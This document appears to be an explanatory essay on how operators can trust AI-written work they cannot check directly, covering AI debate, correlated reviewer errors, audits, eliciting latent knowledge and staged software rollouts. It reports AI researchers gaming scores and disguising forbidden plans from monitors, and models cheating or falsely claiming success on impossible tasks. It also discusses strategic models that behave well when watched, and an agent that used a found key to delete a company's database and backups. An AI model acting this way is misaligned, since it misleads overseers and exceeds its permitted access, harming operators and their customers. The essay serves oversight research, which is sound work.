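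When Carro and colleagues replaced the people with AI judges, the results varied by model. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from about 85 to 90 per cent but lowered the accuracy of Gemma-3-4B, a small model, from 72 to 48 per cent. Weak judges may do better when the models advising them cooperate. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) had two advisers work through their disagreement together, step by step. Compared with debate, this improved the weakest judge's performance by 6.3 per cent on average but made two stronger judges slightly worse.

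### When the gap in ability grows

The judges in these experiments weren't far less capable than the debaters. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) estimated what happens as the gap widens. They had models of different strengths play four games in which one side tries to catch or see through the other, and fitted curves to the results. They measured ability in Elo points, the chess rating system in which a player 400 points ahead wins about ten times for every loss.

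At a gap of 400 points, they estimate that the weaker side succeeds in 51.7 per cent of debates, 13.5 per cent of games of Mafia, where players have to identify a liar, and 9.4 per cent of games about an AI system that tries to escape from its company. The estimate is 10.0 per cent for the game closest to the grid company's problem, in which one model hides a back door in a short program and another has to spot it. The rates fall further for wider gaps.

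A judge who picked a side at random would be right 50 per cent of the time, so the figure for debate is less impressive than it sounds beside the others. It is more encouraging that stronger judges scored higher and that more capable debaters were no harder to judge.

These estimates already assume the best available chain of helpers, in which a trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which then checks a stronger one still. Every check in the chain has to work, so three checks that each work 90 per cent of the time will all work only 73 per cent of the time. The back-door estimate may be too pessimistic because it comes from the fitted curves, whereas in the actual games even the strongest attackers didn't do significantly better than 50 per cent against the weakest reviewers. However, the back doors were simple, and a person could often have seen them.

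### Reviewers with the same blind spots

A second AI reviewer can catch bad changes that the first misses, but probably fewer than it would if the two made mistakes independently. Suppose each misses 20 per cent of bad changes. Out of 1,000 bad changes, the first misses 200. If their mistakes were independent, the second would miss 20 per cent of those, and 40 would get past both. But the changes the first reviewer missed are probably harder than average, and the two may have learned to make the same mistakes. If the second misses 60 per cent of the 200, 120 get past both, three times as many as a company would expect if it assumed independence.

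AI models tend to make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time on average, compared with 33 per cent if they had picked at random. The overlap was greater for models from the same company, and also for more accurate models, even when different companies had made them. A business that buys the two best models to review its output may therefore get less variety than it hopes.

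This 60 per cent measures something different from the 60 per cent in the example above. Kim and colleagues looked only at questions that both models got wrong, while the grid company needs to know how often the second reviewer misses a fault that the first has missed. It can estimate this by planting faults. If the first reviewer misses 10 of 50 and the second misses 6 of those 10, the estimate is 60 per cent, but the sample is so small that the company should plant more.

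Taking a majority vote among AI models doesn't solve the problem, because they often make the same mistakes. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) put legal questions to 15 models. When models got a question wrong, they picked the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time on average. The majority was right on 84.3 per cent of questions and the best single model on 90.5 per cent, but at least one model was right on 98.4 per cent. A model that is alone in having the correct answer is outvoted, but if it can cite the article of law that settles the question, a person can look it up. An operator should therefore ask her AI reviewers for objections she can check, and read even those that only one reviewer raises.

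Letting the reviewers talk until they agree may be worse still. In Carro and colleagues' panels of three identical AI judges, outnumbered judges switched to the majority view 26 per cent of the time when they were right and 18 per cent when they were wrong. The pattern seemed to reverse in panels that mixed different models.

*LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) found that all 37 models it tested got the same 160 questions wrong, out of more than 12,000. The answer key may have been wrong for a few of these, but another model of the same sort would probably not have helped much with the rest. The second check should work differently from the first, as with laboratory assays. For example, a test that runs a program can catch a fault that every model misses when reading the code.

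### AI researchers under AI review

An Anthropic project shows how much people already rely on such reviewers, and what else they need. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), copies of Claude Opus 4.8 invented ways to train smaller models out of ten kinds of bad behaviour, such as deception and agreeing with users' false beliefs. The copies proposed 1,601 methods, far more than people could check by rerunning them.

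AI systems did much of the inspecting. Before each method could run, another copy of Claude Opus 4.8 read its code to see whether it broke the rules, for example by using test data. A second monitor compared the code with a written description of the method. Afterwards, a monitor searched the records for cheating, and Claude Opus 4.8 reviewed whatever it flagged. They confirmed cheating in 39 methods, or 2.4 per cent. In 26 cases, the AI researcher had resubmitted the same model to try for a lucky score. In eight, it had tried to mislead the reviewer by disguising a forbidden plan.

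The same model did the research and much of the reviewing, so 2.4 per cent is best read as a minimum. If the monitors caught only 40 per cent of the cheating, the true figure would be about 6 per cent.

Besides using the monitors, the project scored each trained model on a test that the AI researchers had never seen. The top method beat the untrained model on that test for all ten kinds of behaviour. The best methods also did well on larger models and in automated audits, whose results nobody had used to choose them. Some of these scores came from AI graders, so they aren't fully independent either, but they measured the trained models' behaviour, which a persuasive description couldn't change.

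The best AI methods also beat the best ideas from 28 human researchers on all seven kinds of behaviour that the humans had worked on, though Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is unfair. The humans could not revise the ideas they submitted, while the AI system's score was the best of about 150 attempts, so luck will have inflated it. The arrangement also relied on good tests that already existed. Chen and colleagues warn that it may not work for research that is hard to supervise, where nobody has a test and the people judging the work can miss errors.

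### What a clean report is worth

Companies also use AI reviewers for ordinary code. At the company He and colleagues followed, AI now reviews most changes. TechRadar's *Nearly all software teams admit to shipping AI-generated code* reports a survey by TestMu AI, which sells software-testing tools. Of the teams that used one AI model to judge another's code, 29 per cent shipped code they didn't understand, compared with 15 per cent of the other teams.

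This is only a correlation, and it comes from a vendor that benefits if people worry about unchecked code. AI judges may make teams careless, or teams with too much code to read may be more likely to buy AI judges. TechRadar gives no sample size. It also reports that 81 per cent of teams have merged code they didn't fully understand, and doesn't explain how that fits with the lower figures. Code that nobody understands may still work well, so the survey doesn't show that AI judges let more faults through.

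Leike hopes that an AI helper will improve the operator's judgement rather than just replace it. People would train an assistant on tasks they can evaluate, use it to evaluate harder ones, train a better assistant on those, and so on. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, are more pessimistic about models that check models. They describe this as AI evaluating AI "with no external ground truth", and point out that if training has taught a model a consistent error, asking it again will produce the same error.

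Which of them is right depends largely on what the helper reports. If the helper reports that the grid program overloads a cable when demand falls below 20 gigawatts at night, the engineer can run that case. If the cable overloads, she has confirmed a fault that she might never have found in 900,000 lines of code, and it doesn't matter how the helper found it or whether anyone should trust the helper in general.

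If the helper reports no faults, she has no test to run. She is then relying on the helper to have a low miss rate instead of relying on the producer, so the unverified step has moved to another system. Leike concedes that knowing when to trust the assistant is a central unsolved problem, because at the higher levels it does work that people can't evaluate directly. He also worries that a system might learn to recognise which tasks people can't check and behave differently on those.

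A clean report can still be useful, because the company can estimate a reviewer's miss rate by planting faults, which is easier than judging the whole program. A pair of AI reviewers that misses 12 per cent of faults may be good enough for the page that displays fuel costs, but the engineer should still read the code that decides how much power each cable carries, preferably before she sees the reviewers' findings.

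## Relying on the producer's record

A patient who can't judge a surgeon's technique can still ask how many heart operations the surgeon has done and how many of those patients died. Likewise, an operator who can't judge an output can look at how often its producer has been right before.

Relying on the producer's record is a form of what Carlsmith calls process-focused evaluation, which examines whatever made the output. To find out whether a string theory textbook is accurate, for example, you could ask who wrote it and who reviewed it. You could also try to follow its arguments, which would be output-focused evaluation because it examines the book itself.

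Most real judgements mix the two. In one of Carlsmith's examples, a detective believes Bob's alibi partly because it is detailed and consistent, and partly because he doubts that Bob could invent such a story. If Bob were superintelligent, he could invent it easily, and the alibi would be much weaker evidence. An employer's review might catch honest mistakes in a programmer's code but miss bugs he hid on purpose. Her review is good enough if she has other reasons to think he isn't hiding any. Employers often have such reasons with people they know, but Carlsmith expects these reasons to be harder to get for AI systems.

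### Believing what you can't check

*Epistemic Dependence* (Hardwig, 1985) argues that a layman can have good reasons to believe something without having evidence for it himself, as long as he has good reasons to believe that an expert has good reasons to believe it. This holds even if the layman couldn't do the research or understand it. Otherwise, Hardwig says, people's beliefs would become less rational as their society learned more, because each person could check a smaller part of what was known.

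Hardwig concedes that a layman can spot only the more obvious quacks. A layman who asks other experts about an expert then depends on them, and the chain of reliance has to end with somebody who has the evidence. If three AI systems vouch for the grid program because each has read the others' reports, and none has run the program, nobody in the chain has the evidence.

Hardwig also thinks a layman can't rationally refuse to defer to someone he acknowledges as an expert. His claim is about belief, so the operator of an expert AI system still has to decide whether to act. She can accept that the program is 98 per cent likely to work and still refuse to run it, because a 2 per cent chance of a blackout is too high.

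The philosopher Alvin Goldman is more hopeful that laypeople can check experts. A layman who can't follow an astronomer's calculations can still see whether an eclipse happens on the day she predicted. If her predictions keep coming true, he has evidence that she knows her subject.

Durán and Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for Trust*, make a similar case for computer simulations, which can involve far more steps than anyone could follow. They argue that people can trust the results if the simulation is a reliable process. Evidence of reliability includes past successes and failures, tests against measurements, results that survive small changes to the assumptions, and expert knowledge of the subject. The operator needs some of this evidence herself, since a process could be reliable without anyone knowing it. *Responsible Assessment of Beliefs Based on Computational Results* makes the related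 point that the people responsible for a system can't just assume its results are correct.

Koskinen argues in *We Have no Satisfactory Social Epistemology of AI-Based Science* that existing accounts don't explain how scientists can depend on opaque AI systems. On the usual view, scientists who can't check a colleague's work have to trust her, and they can only trust someone who can answer for what she does, which an AI system can't do.

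This objection matters little when the producer has a good record and the task is familiar. People rely on thermometers, for example, even though a thermometer can't be held accountable. The objection matters more when the task is new. A surgeon who has never done a certain operation will usually say so, partly because she would have to answer for the result. An operator can't assume that a producer will give the same warning.

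### How to keep a record

The grid company can start by mixing questions whose answers it already knows into the producer's ordinary work. For example, it could ask how much power each cable carried during a storm last March, which its meters recorded. The producer mustn't have seen the readings, and the question should look like any other.

*Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl et al., 2026) suggests two other sources of known answers for research tasks. One is finished research too recent to be in the producer's training data. The other is questions that an expert can judge easily but a non-expert can't. A company that can afford an expert for only one week could have her answer 40 such questions, then use her answers to test both the producer and its own reviewers.

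The company should also audit some real outputs in depth. It should choose them at random after the producer has delivered the work, because staff who choose for themselves will tend to pick whatever looks easy to check. An engineer might spend a week auditing a single change, including running tests she wouldn't normally have time for.

If the producer says how confident it is, the company can compare this with how often it is right. Suppose the company audits 200 of its answers:

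| Stated confidence | Answers audited | Right | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 50 | 36 | 72% |
| 90% | 50 | 44 | 88% |
| 99% | 100 | 92 | 92% |

In the first two rows, the producer was right about as often as it claimed. In the third, it was wrong eight times instead of about once, so the company should treat "99 per cent" as roughly 92. Even perfectly calibrated confidence may not help anyone decide which answers to check. For example, a producer that is right 85 per cent of the time could claim 85 per cent confidence in every answer.

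The company should keep separate records for each type of task. Suppose producer A gets 95 per cent of easy tasks right and 60 per cent of hard ones, while producer B gets 98 and 70 per cent. B is better at both, but if A has done 900 easy tasks and 100 hard ones, and B the reverse, A scores 91.5 per cent overall and B scores 72.8. Similarly, surgeons who take the sickest patients can have worse overall results than less skilled surgeons.

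### What 200 clean audits show

Suppose the company audits 200 outputs and finds no errors. By the 3/*n* rule, it can be fairly confident that the error rate is below 3/200, or 1.5 per cent. That still allows up to 150 bad outputs among the next 10,000.

The bound applies only to errors that the audit would find. If an audit catches 60 per cent of bad outputs, 200 audits provide only as much evidence as 120 perfect ones, and the bound rises to 2.5 per cent. The bound also applies only to outputs like those in the sample. If 180 of the 200 were routine schedule changes and 20 were plans for severe storms, the error rate for storm plans could be as high as 14 per cent. The company should therefore audit storm plans at a higher rate than routine changes, since a mistake in a storm plan would do more harm.

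A record also covers only one version of the producer. The surgeon will probably change little in a year, but developers may replace an AI model within months, and the new model can make different mistakes. The old record is still some evidence about the new model, as a hospital's reputation is about a surgeon it has just hired, but the company should repeat the known-answer questions and audit more heavily for a while.

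### Errors that audits don't find

The company can audit only outputs that people can check given enough time, but it wanted the record mainly for the outputs they can't check. Suppose a tenth of the producer's outputs are plans that no engineer could assess even in a month. If 30 per cent of those plans are bad, then 3 per cent of all outputs are bad, even if every output the company can audit is perfect.

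Training can make this worse. Bowkis and colleagues, who work at the UK's AI Security Institute, point out that when developers train a system on human approval, the remaining errors tend to be those that people don't notice. Suppose 100 of every 1,000 outputs are bad, and reviewers would recognise 80 of those as bad. Training then eliminates 75 of the 80 but none of the other 20. The error rate that reviewers find falls from 8 per cent to 0.5 per cent, a factor of 16, but the true rate falls only from 10 per cent to 2.5 per cent, a factor of four. Reviewers now catch 20 per cent of the bad outputs, down from 80 per cent.

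AI systems may also make mistakes that no person would, so reviewers don't think to look for them. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of an AI system doing research that tests whether another model is secretly working against its developers, and names the file "scheming_test.py". The model being tested might read the file name and change its behavior.

Even outputs that are individually sound can mislead when someone combines them. Bowkis and colleagues imagine one AI system writing ten research papers that each support the conclusion that its successor is safe. If all ten rely on the same theory of how AI systems behave, and that theory has a 5 per cent chance of being false, there is about a 5 per cent chance that they all fail together. Someone who counts them as ten separate pieces of evidence will be too confident, and so will an operator who counts 200 good outputs from one producer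 as 200 separate pieces.

### From easy tasks to hard ones

A good record is evidence about uncheckable work only to the extent that skill and honesty carry over from easy tasks to hard ones. Researchers can study this using easy and hard tasks whose answers they know. Carlsmith suggests imagining physics problems at three levels of difficulty, where people can check the answers at levels 1 and 2 but not 3. They train a system on level 1 and test it on level 2. If it does well, that is some evidence that it will also do well on level 3.

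Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI tried something related in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023). They had a weak model label examples, mistakes included, and trained a stronger model on the labels, with the weak model standing in for human supervisors. They measured the result by the share of the performance gap that the strong model recovered:

(strong model trained on weak labels − weak model) / (strong model trained on correct labels − weak model)

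If the three scores are 75, 60 and 90 per cent, the strong model has recovered half the gap. GPT-4 recovered roughly that much on language tasks when supervised by a model at the level of GPT-2, so it did much better than its supervisor. It recovered far less when predicting which chatbot answers people would prefer, a task closer to what an operator needs. The models are now old, but people still use the measure. By 2026, according to Bowkis and colleagues, AI agents were searching for training methods that recover more of the gap.

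Later results are mixed. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2024) found that models trained on easy questions often answered hard ones about as well as models trained on hard questions did. But in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025) sorted questions more finely by difficulty and found that training at one level often failed to help across the whole range.

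Bad behavior learned on one task can carry over to unrelated ones. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o to write insecure code without telling the user. The model then gave harmful or hostile answers about a fifth of the time on a chosen set of questions unrelated to code.

Honesty also seems to decline on harder tasks. Bowkis and colleagues cite the developers' tests on impossible coding tasks, in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45 per cent of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed success 29 per cent of the time. An operator who had seen these systems work only on possible tasks would have expected much lower rates. People can catch many of these cheats today, but they might miss them on a task they couldn't assess.

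All of these experiments needed correct answers to the hard questions, and even the formula above requires a model trained on correct labels. Bowkis and colleagues therefore conclude that transfer to a task can't be measured directly if nobody can judge the task. Developers would need either a theory that predicts transfer or better ways to judge the task, such as debate.

The record still has some use. The grid company could sort its past tasks by difficulty and see how the error rate changes. If it goes from 1 per cent to 2 and then to 4, the company might guess 8 per cent for tasks slightly harder than any it has audited. That would be a reasonable guess for those tasks, but a very poor one for a plan far beyond anything its engineers understand.

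### The diamond in the vault

A record of correct answers can also mislead because people decide which answers count as correct. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2021), Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu describe an AI system that controls many locks and traps to guard a diamond in a vault. People choose among its plans by looking at the camera footage it predicts. As with Hubinger's diamond behind a screen, a plan can fool the camera, for example by letting a thief tape a photograph over the lens.

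The system may well contain the information that the diamond is gone, since it can predict the effect of the photograph. Christiano and colleagues want to train a "reporter", an extra part of the system that answers questions using the system's information. People would ask whether the diamond is still there and reward the answers they believe are right. But two very different reporters could do well in this training. A *direct translator* reports the information in the system, while a *human simulator* predicts what a person watching the camera would believe and reports that.

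| What has happened | What people believe | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| The diamond is there | It is there | "There" | "There" |
| A thief took it in full view | It has gone | "Gone" | "Gone" |
| A thief took it and left a photograph | It is there | "There is only a photograph" | "There" |

People can't distinguish the two reporters in the first two cases. In the third, they give the human simulator full marks and penalise the translator. Yudkowsky similarly argues that human raters' errors follow regular patterns, so the best prediction of their ratings includes those errors.

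One remedy is to stage thefts that are hidden by a photograph and have someone who knows the truth grade the reporter's answers. This would penalise a reporter that simulates an ordinary viewer. But the reporter could learn to simulate the better-informed grader instead, and it would still give the wrong answer about a trick that the grader couldn't detect.

Another idea is to favour the simpler reporter. The system has already worked out where the diamond is, so a reporter that looks this up should be simpler than one that simulates a person's reasoning. But if the system represents the vault as trillions of atoms, translating that into "the diamond has gone" could be more complicated than the simulation.

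Christiano and colleagues considered many such remedies and found none fully satisfactory. But they wanted a method that would work even in the worst case they could imagine, so their failure to find one doesn't show that today's systems usually simulate their graders.

An operator should score the producer against measurements instead of opinions where she can. A producer can get a perfect record by agreeing with the engineer who judges its forecasts of cable loads, but not if the operator checks those forecasts against meter readings. The most useful known-answer questions are those that experienced engineers usually get wrong, because a producer that only repeats what engineers believe will get them wrong too.

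### A producer that behaves when people are watching

Point 31 of Yudkowsky's list on MIRI's website is about a producer that, unlike those discussed so far, tries to mislead people. A system that understands its situation can choose its visible outputs to deceive people, including about how capable it is. Yudkowsky concludes that people can't rely on its behaviour to learn anything it might want to hide.

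If an honest producer and a strategic one would both pass every audit, passing doesn't help to tell them apart. An operator who thought there was a 1 per cent chance that the producer was strategic should still think so after 200 clean audits. Researchers have found that models sometimes recognise when they are being tested, so this worry applies to current systems as well as future ones.

Random audits are useful because the producer can't know which outputs the company will choose. Suppose the company audits 5 per cent of outputs and an audit catches 60 per cent of sabotage. Each act of sabotage then has a 3 per cent chance of discovery. A producer that sabotages 100 outputs has a 95 per cent chance of being caught at least once, but one that sabotages a single output has a 97 per cent chance of going undetected. Random audits also don't cover outputs that nobody could audit, and a capable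 producer may be able to tell which those are.

The company can't safely test for the worst behaviour either. Testing directly whether a producer would black out the country if it could would require giving it a real opportunity to do so. Carlsmith calls this the problem of "generalization without room for mistakes" in *Giving AIs safe motivations*.

Carlsmith accepts much of this but thinks people still have three options. The first is to rely on the systems they need, which may not be strategic deceivers. In 2025, he thought it quite unlikely that existing models were scheming, and he expected the first systems able to do expert research to be fairly similar to them if they arrived soon. There is some support for this, but caution is still warranted, because the AI researchers that disguised forbidden plans from their reviewers in Anthropic's project were being deceptive, even if they were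 only trying to get a better score.

The second option is to detect or prevent scheming. People can study how a system behaves in many situations and examine its internals. Anthropic wants to check whether a model reaches its answers "for the right reason", as well as whether the answers look harmless. If such methods worked well enough, an operator could learn that the producer was trying to help even when she couldn't judge its work. Carlsmith thinks weaker methods would help too, but warns that a capable system might learn to manipulate their results.

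The third option is to use a system that may be scheming, but only for work that people can check thoroughly. Carlsmith finds this frightening and would do it only temporarily. Carlsmith says the checks on the output would have to make up for whatever people couldn't learn about the system that produced it. People would also have to keep the system from doing harm in other ways and from deliberately doing worse work than it could.

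Ordinary scientific review is a poor guide to how well this would go, because reviewers have rarely had to deal with sabotage. Carlsmith wonders whether Einstein could have led physicists to accept a false theory if they had been watching for deception. He thinks experiments and formal proofs would limit a saboteur much more than verbal argument would.

That fits the grid company's situation fairly well. If the company comes to suspect the producer of deception, a clean record is no longer a reason to run the program. But the small separate program that checks tomorrow's schedule against each cable's limit still works just as well, provided the producer didn't write it.

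## Releasing in stages and keeping a way back

After the grid company has read, tested and audited what it can, it may still not know whether a program is safe. It can then limit the damage from a mistake by trying the program in an isolated copy of the real system, giving it to a few customers first, and keeping a tested way to go back to the old program.

Releasing in stages and keeping a way back are necessary because some faults get past good checks. Osmani reports that Anthropic looked back at the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai, its chatbot's website, and found that an automated AI review of every change would have caught roughly a third of them, so the rest would still have reached users.

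Suppose an AI system has written a program for a company to schedule overnight charging for 100,000 customers' electric cars. Each owner says when she needs the car, and the program picks the cheapest hours before then. The company already has an older program that does this safely but wastes money.

### Trying the program in a copy

The company can start by running the new program beside the old one. Both receive the same live data about cars and prices, but only the old program's instructions reach the chargers. Each morning, engineers compare the two sets of instructions and look for cars that the new program would have left uncharged. Google's *Canarying Releases*, a guide for people who run online services, calls this "traffic teeing".

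This gives the new program realistic data, but the data don't reflect the new program's decisions. If it would have charged a car at 1 a.m., the data at 2 a.m. will still show a half-empty battery, because the old program waited. The company can connect the new program to simulated chargers instead, but that shows only what happens in the simulation. The simulation can run faster than real time, though. If a simulated night takes one minute, the company can try 60 nights in an hour.

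It can also send the copy made-up requests, which is safer than using real customers if the copy is properly cut off from live systems. Google warns that sending made-up requests to a billing system could charge people's credit cards. Made-up requests also miss many of the situations that build up in a system after months of use, so some faults will appear only when real customers use the program.

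### From 1 per cent to everyone

In a *staged rollout*, the company puts the program into effect for a small share of customers first and widens only if nothing goes wrong. Google calls the first group the "canary", after the birds that miners took underground because gas affected them sooner than people. The other customers are the control group. For the charging program, a rollout might go like this:

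1. Engineers install the new program beside the old one and check that they can switch a home back.
2. A computer picks 1,000 homes at random, or 1 per cent. The company's own staff could go first, but they may have newer chargers than most customers.
3. For a week, engineers compare these homes with the others. They watch for the clearest signs of trouble, such as chargers that stop responding and cars that aren't ready on time.
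4. If any charger overheats, or if failures exceed those in the control group by more than a margin set beforehand, the system automatically returns all 1,000 homes to the old program.
5. If neither happens, the company extends the program to 10,000 homes for another week. It keeps the same stopping rule and adds measures that need more data, such as complaints, charging costs and the load on local cables.
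6. If that week also goes well, everyone gets the new program. Engineers keep watching and keep the old program ready for three months.

The company should compare homes in the same week, because a cold spell could look like a fault if it compared them with the week before. It also needs separate figures for each version. In Google's example, a new version handles only 5 per cent of requests and fails on 20 per cent of those. The overall error rate rises by one percentage point, which could easily go unnoticed among other errors.

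The margin in the stopping rule is hard to choose because one that is too wide lets bad releases through, while one that is too narrow stops so many good releases that engineers start to ignore the rule. Google suggests watching no more than about a dozen measures, partly for this reason. Like the ministry with its housing plan, the company should decide what counts as failure before it starts.

Companies differ in how long they wait at each stage. Apple's *Release a version update in phases* describes a seven-day schedule for sending an app update to 1, 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and then 100 per cent of users with automatic updates. Developers can pause it for up to 30 days in total. Graphite, which sells tools to programmers, quotes Amazon as waiting at least an hour after the first machine in a stage, at least 12 hours after the first group of regions, and two to four hours after each later group.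 Amazon also waits for a minimum number of requests, because a new feature isn't tested during an hour when nobody uses it.

Staged releases have a decent record, though most of the evidence comes from companies describing their own practice. According to Davidovich and Chamley's *Canary analysis*, the navigation app Waze estimates that staged releases can prevent a quarter of its incidents, including most of those that users would notice. Dauginis and Chen's *Deployment Confidence in Era of AI Coding* argues that companies will need staging more as AI systems write more of their code. Their company, CloudKitchens, already stages over 80 per cent of its service releases. Outside software, drug trials and phased policies work in much the same way.

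### A fault in one home in 2,000

Suppose the new program makes one charger in 2,000 switch off until an engineer visits. The chance that at least one of *n* homes has the fault is

1 − (1 − 1/2,000)ⁿ

If a fault disables about one charger in 2,000, releasing to 1,000 homes has a 39 per cent chance of revealing it, so the 1 per cent stage will probably show nothing. With 10,000 homes, the chance is over 99 per cent. If the company stops the release there, about five customers lose their chargers instead of 50.

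But the company must also recognise the fault when it appears. Suppose one charger in 1,000 breaks down each week for ordinary reasons. With 10,000 homes, the company should expect 10 breakdowns a week if the program is sound and 15 if it is faulty. A rule that stops the rollout at 16 or more would stop a sound program about 5 per cent of the time and a faulty one only about 43 per cent of the time. Engineers can do better by examining the broken chargers. The fault is much easier to see if five of them are the same old model and all stopped just after midnight.

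Now suppose the fault appears only after 60 days, when a log fills the charger's memory. The first 1,000 homes get the program on day 0, the next 9,000 on day 7, and the rest on day 14. The engineers see no sign of the fault at any stage, however closely they watch. When the first charger fails on day 60, most customers have been using the program for 46 days.

Staging can still help a little here. The first 10,000 homes reach their sixtieth day at least a week before the other 90,000, and about five of them will have the fault. The company can then save most of its customers from the problem, but only if it can still go back and has kept comparing the groups after everybody got the program.

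To be 95 per cent sure of seeing the fault before widening the release, the company would need about 6,000 homes in the first stage, by the 3/*n* rule, and would have to wait more than 60 days. It can't wait that long for every release, and it has no particular reason to choose 60 days unless somebody knows about the log. It could find the same fault in an afternoon by running the simulated chargers through 100 nights, if the simulation includes their memory limits.

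### CrowdStrike's 78 minutes

Releasing in stages is best at catching faults that show immediately. One such fault caused a worldwide outage because CrowdStrike, which sells security software that runs deep inside Windows, had skipped the stages. At 04:09 UTC on 19 July 2024, it sent out an update meant to help detect new kinds of attack. Machines that received the update crashed, and CrowdStrike withdrew it 78 minutes later.

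People at CrowdStrike, not an AI system, had written the update, but the company's customers were in much the same position as an operator who runs AI-written code. They relied on a file they had no practical way to check.

According to CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024), the company released new versions of its main software to its own staff first, then to early adopters, and then to everyone. Customers could also choose to stay one or two versions behind. The faulty file belonged to a faster kind of update, called Rapid Response Content, which was not released in stages and which customers couldn't delay.

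CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crash to an update that required the software to examine a 21st value when the software supplied only 20. When the software tried to read the missing value, it read past the end of the list in memory, and Windows crashed. The mismatch had existed since February, but earlier updates had accepted anything as the 21st value, so neither normal use nor the 12 automated tests had made the software read it. The program that checked updates before release was built on the assumption that all 21 values would be present.

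CrowdStrike says it trusted the new updates partly because four earlier ones of the same type had worked. It also cites a stress test in March and its confidence in the checking program. But the earlier updates' success was no evidence about a part of the software that none of them had used.

Microsoft estimated at the time that about 8.5 million machines crashed. The Hacker News (2024) puts the number in the millions, and CrowdStrike doesn't give a count. Withdrawing the update protected machines that hadn't yet received it but didn't repair the others. Many of those crashed again each time they started, so people had to fix them by hand. The number of Windows machines running CrowdStrike's software didn't return to about 99 per cent of its earlier level until 29 July.

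CrowdStrike now tests each of these updates on a small group of machines before sending it to successively larger groups. After each step, it waits, collects data, and withdraws the update if problems appear. Customers can choose when and where to install the updates. CrowdStrike also made the software check that a piece of information exists before reading it, and hired two outside companies to review the code.

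The old procedure was meant to protect customers without delay, since a security company that waits a week to send out a defence leaves them exposed to the attack for that long. But this fault crashed machines so quickly that sending the update to a few thousand of them half an hour before the rest would almost certainly have revealed it.

### A way back that works

PocketOS makes software that car rental firms use for reservations and customer records. According to Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*, in April 2026 the AI coding agent Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the company's main database and its backups in nine seconds, with a single request to the company's cloud provider, Railway. For a few days, it looked as though nobody could recover the data.

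Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* gives Railway's account of how an AI agent deleted a user's database. Nobody had told the agent to delete anything. While trying to fix an unrelated problem, it found a digital key on the user's computer that gave access to everything in the account, and it used the key to delete the data. A person who deleted the database through Railway's website would have had 48 hours to change their mind, but a request sent directly by a program took effect immediately.

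Railway recovered the data from its own systems, and the founder of PocketOS confirmed this on 27 April, as Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) reports. Railway then extended the 48-hour delay to requests from programs. Before the data was recovered, some rental firms had been unable to find the records of customers who had come to collect their cars, and the recovery couldn't undo that.

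A Swedish television production lost the finished season of *The Challenge* weeks before its premiere, and the backup had failed. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release* reports that anonymous sources in the newspaper Aftonbladet blamed an AI agent with access to the server, while the broadcaster, TV4, blames human error. In The Insider's *ИИ-агент удалил смонтированный сезон шведского реалити-шоу The Challenge*, TV4's programme director says the main problem was the failed backup. The original footage survived, so editors can make the season again, but Observator News' *Un sezon întreg al unui reality-show, pierdut înainte de premieră* (2026) reports that the premiere has moved from November 2026 to 2027.

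A working backup would have saved the season, no matter who deleted it. A company can test its backup by restoring it to an empty machine every month, timing the restore and checking that the data is complete. It should keep at least one copy where the AI system has no permission to delete anything.

Engineers also need to practice going back to an old program. Some companies keep two complete copies of a system, one running and one on standby, so that they can install the new version on the standby copy and send users back to the other if the new version fails. Google notes that this takes twice the resources. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, recommends putting each new feature behind a switch, which takes fewer resources and lets engineers turn off that feature while the rest of the new version keeps running.

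Neither method repairs data that the new program has changed. If the charging program converts every owner's settings to a format that the old program can't read, going back would work in a test five minutes after installation but fail a day later. The company should therefore practise going back after the new program has done a day of real work.

### Actions that nobody can undo

How much an operator should do before acting depends partly on what she could still change afterwards:

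| Action | Way back | What she can't get back |
|---|---|---|
| Installing a new version of a program | Return to the old version | Whatever the new one did while it ran |
| Deleting data | Restore a backup | Anything recorded since the last backup |
| Paying a supplier | Ask for the money | The money, if the supplier refuses |
| Building a railway line | Close it | Most of the cost, and the years it took |
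| Publishing a finding | Retract it | Its secrecy, because people have read and copied it |
| Releasing an organism that reproduces | Usually none | The environment as it was before |

An operator can often replace an irreversible action with one she can undo. Railway did this by scheduling deletions instead of carrying them out immediately. Abdelwahab's rule is to "make the destructive thing slow, make the recoverable thing fast". A laboratory that isn't sure whether a finding is dangerous can show it to three experts before publishing it. A biologist can study a new organism in a sealed tank.

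Waiting has drawbacks, so it helps to know how much it is worth. In 1974, the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher studied decisions such as whether to build on wild land, where one choice can't be undone and people will learn more later. They showed that someone who compares only today's expected costs and benefits will make the irreversible choice too readily, because that comparison leaves out the chance to use what they learn. The *quasi-option value* is the extra value of keeping the choice open, which equals the value of waiting when you will learn something minus its value when you won't.

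Suppose an AI system designs a soil bacterium that should reduce the need for fertiliser. People in a farming region think there is an 80 per cent chance that the bacterium is harmless and worth £50 million, and a 20 per cent chance that it poisons rivers and does £150 million of net damage. Nobody can remove it once it is in the soil. Waiting a year would cost £5 million in lost benefits if the bacterium is harmless, but a sealed trial during that year would show whether it is.

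- Releasing it now is worth 0.8 × 50 − 0.2 × 150, or £10 million on average.
- Waiting for the trial and releasing it only if it is harmless is worth 0.8 × 45, or £36 million.
- Waiting a year without a trial and then releasing it anyway is worth 0.8 × 45 − 0.2 × 150, or £6 million.

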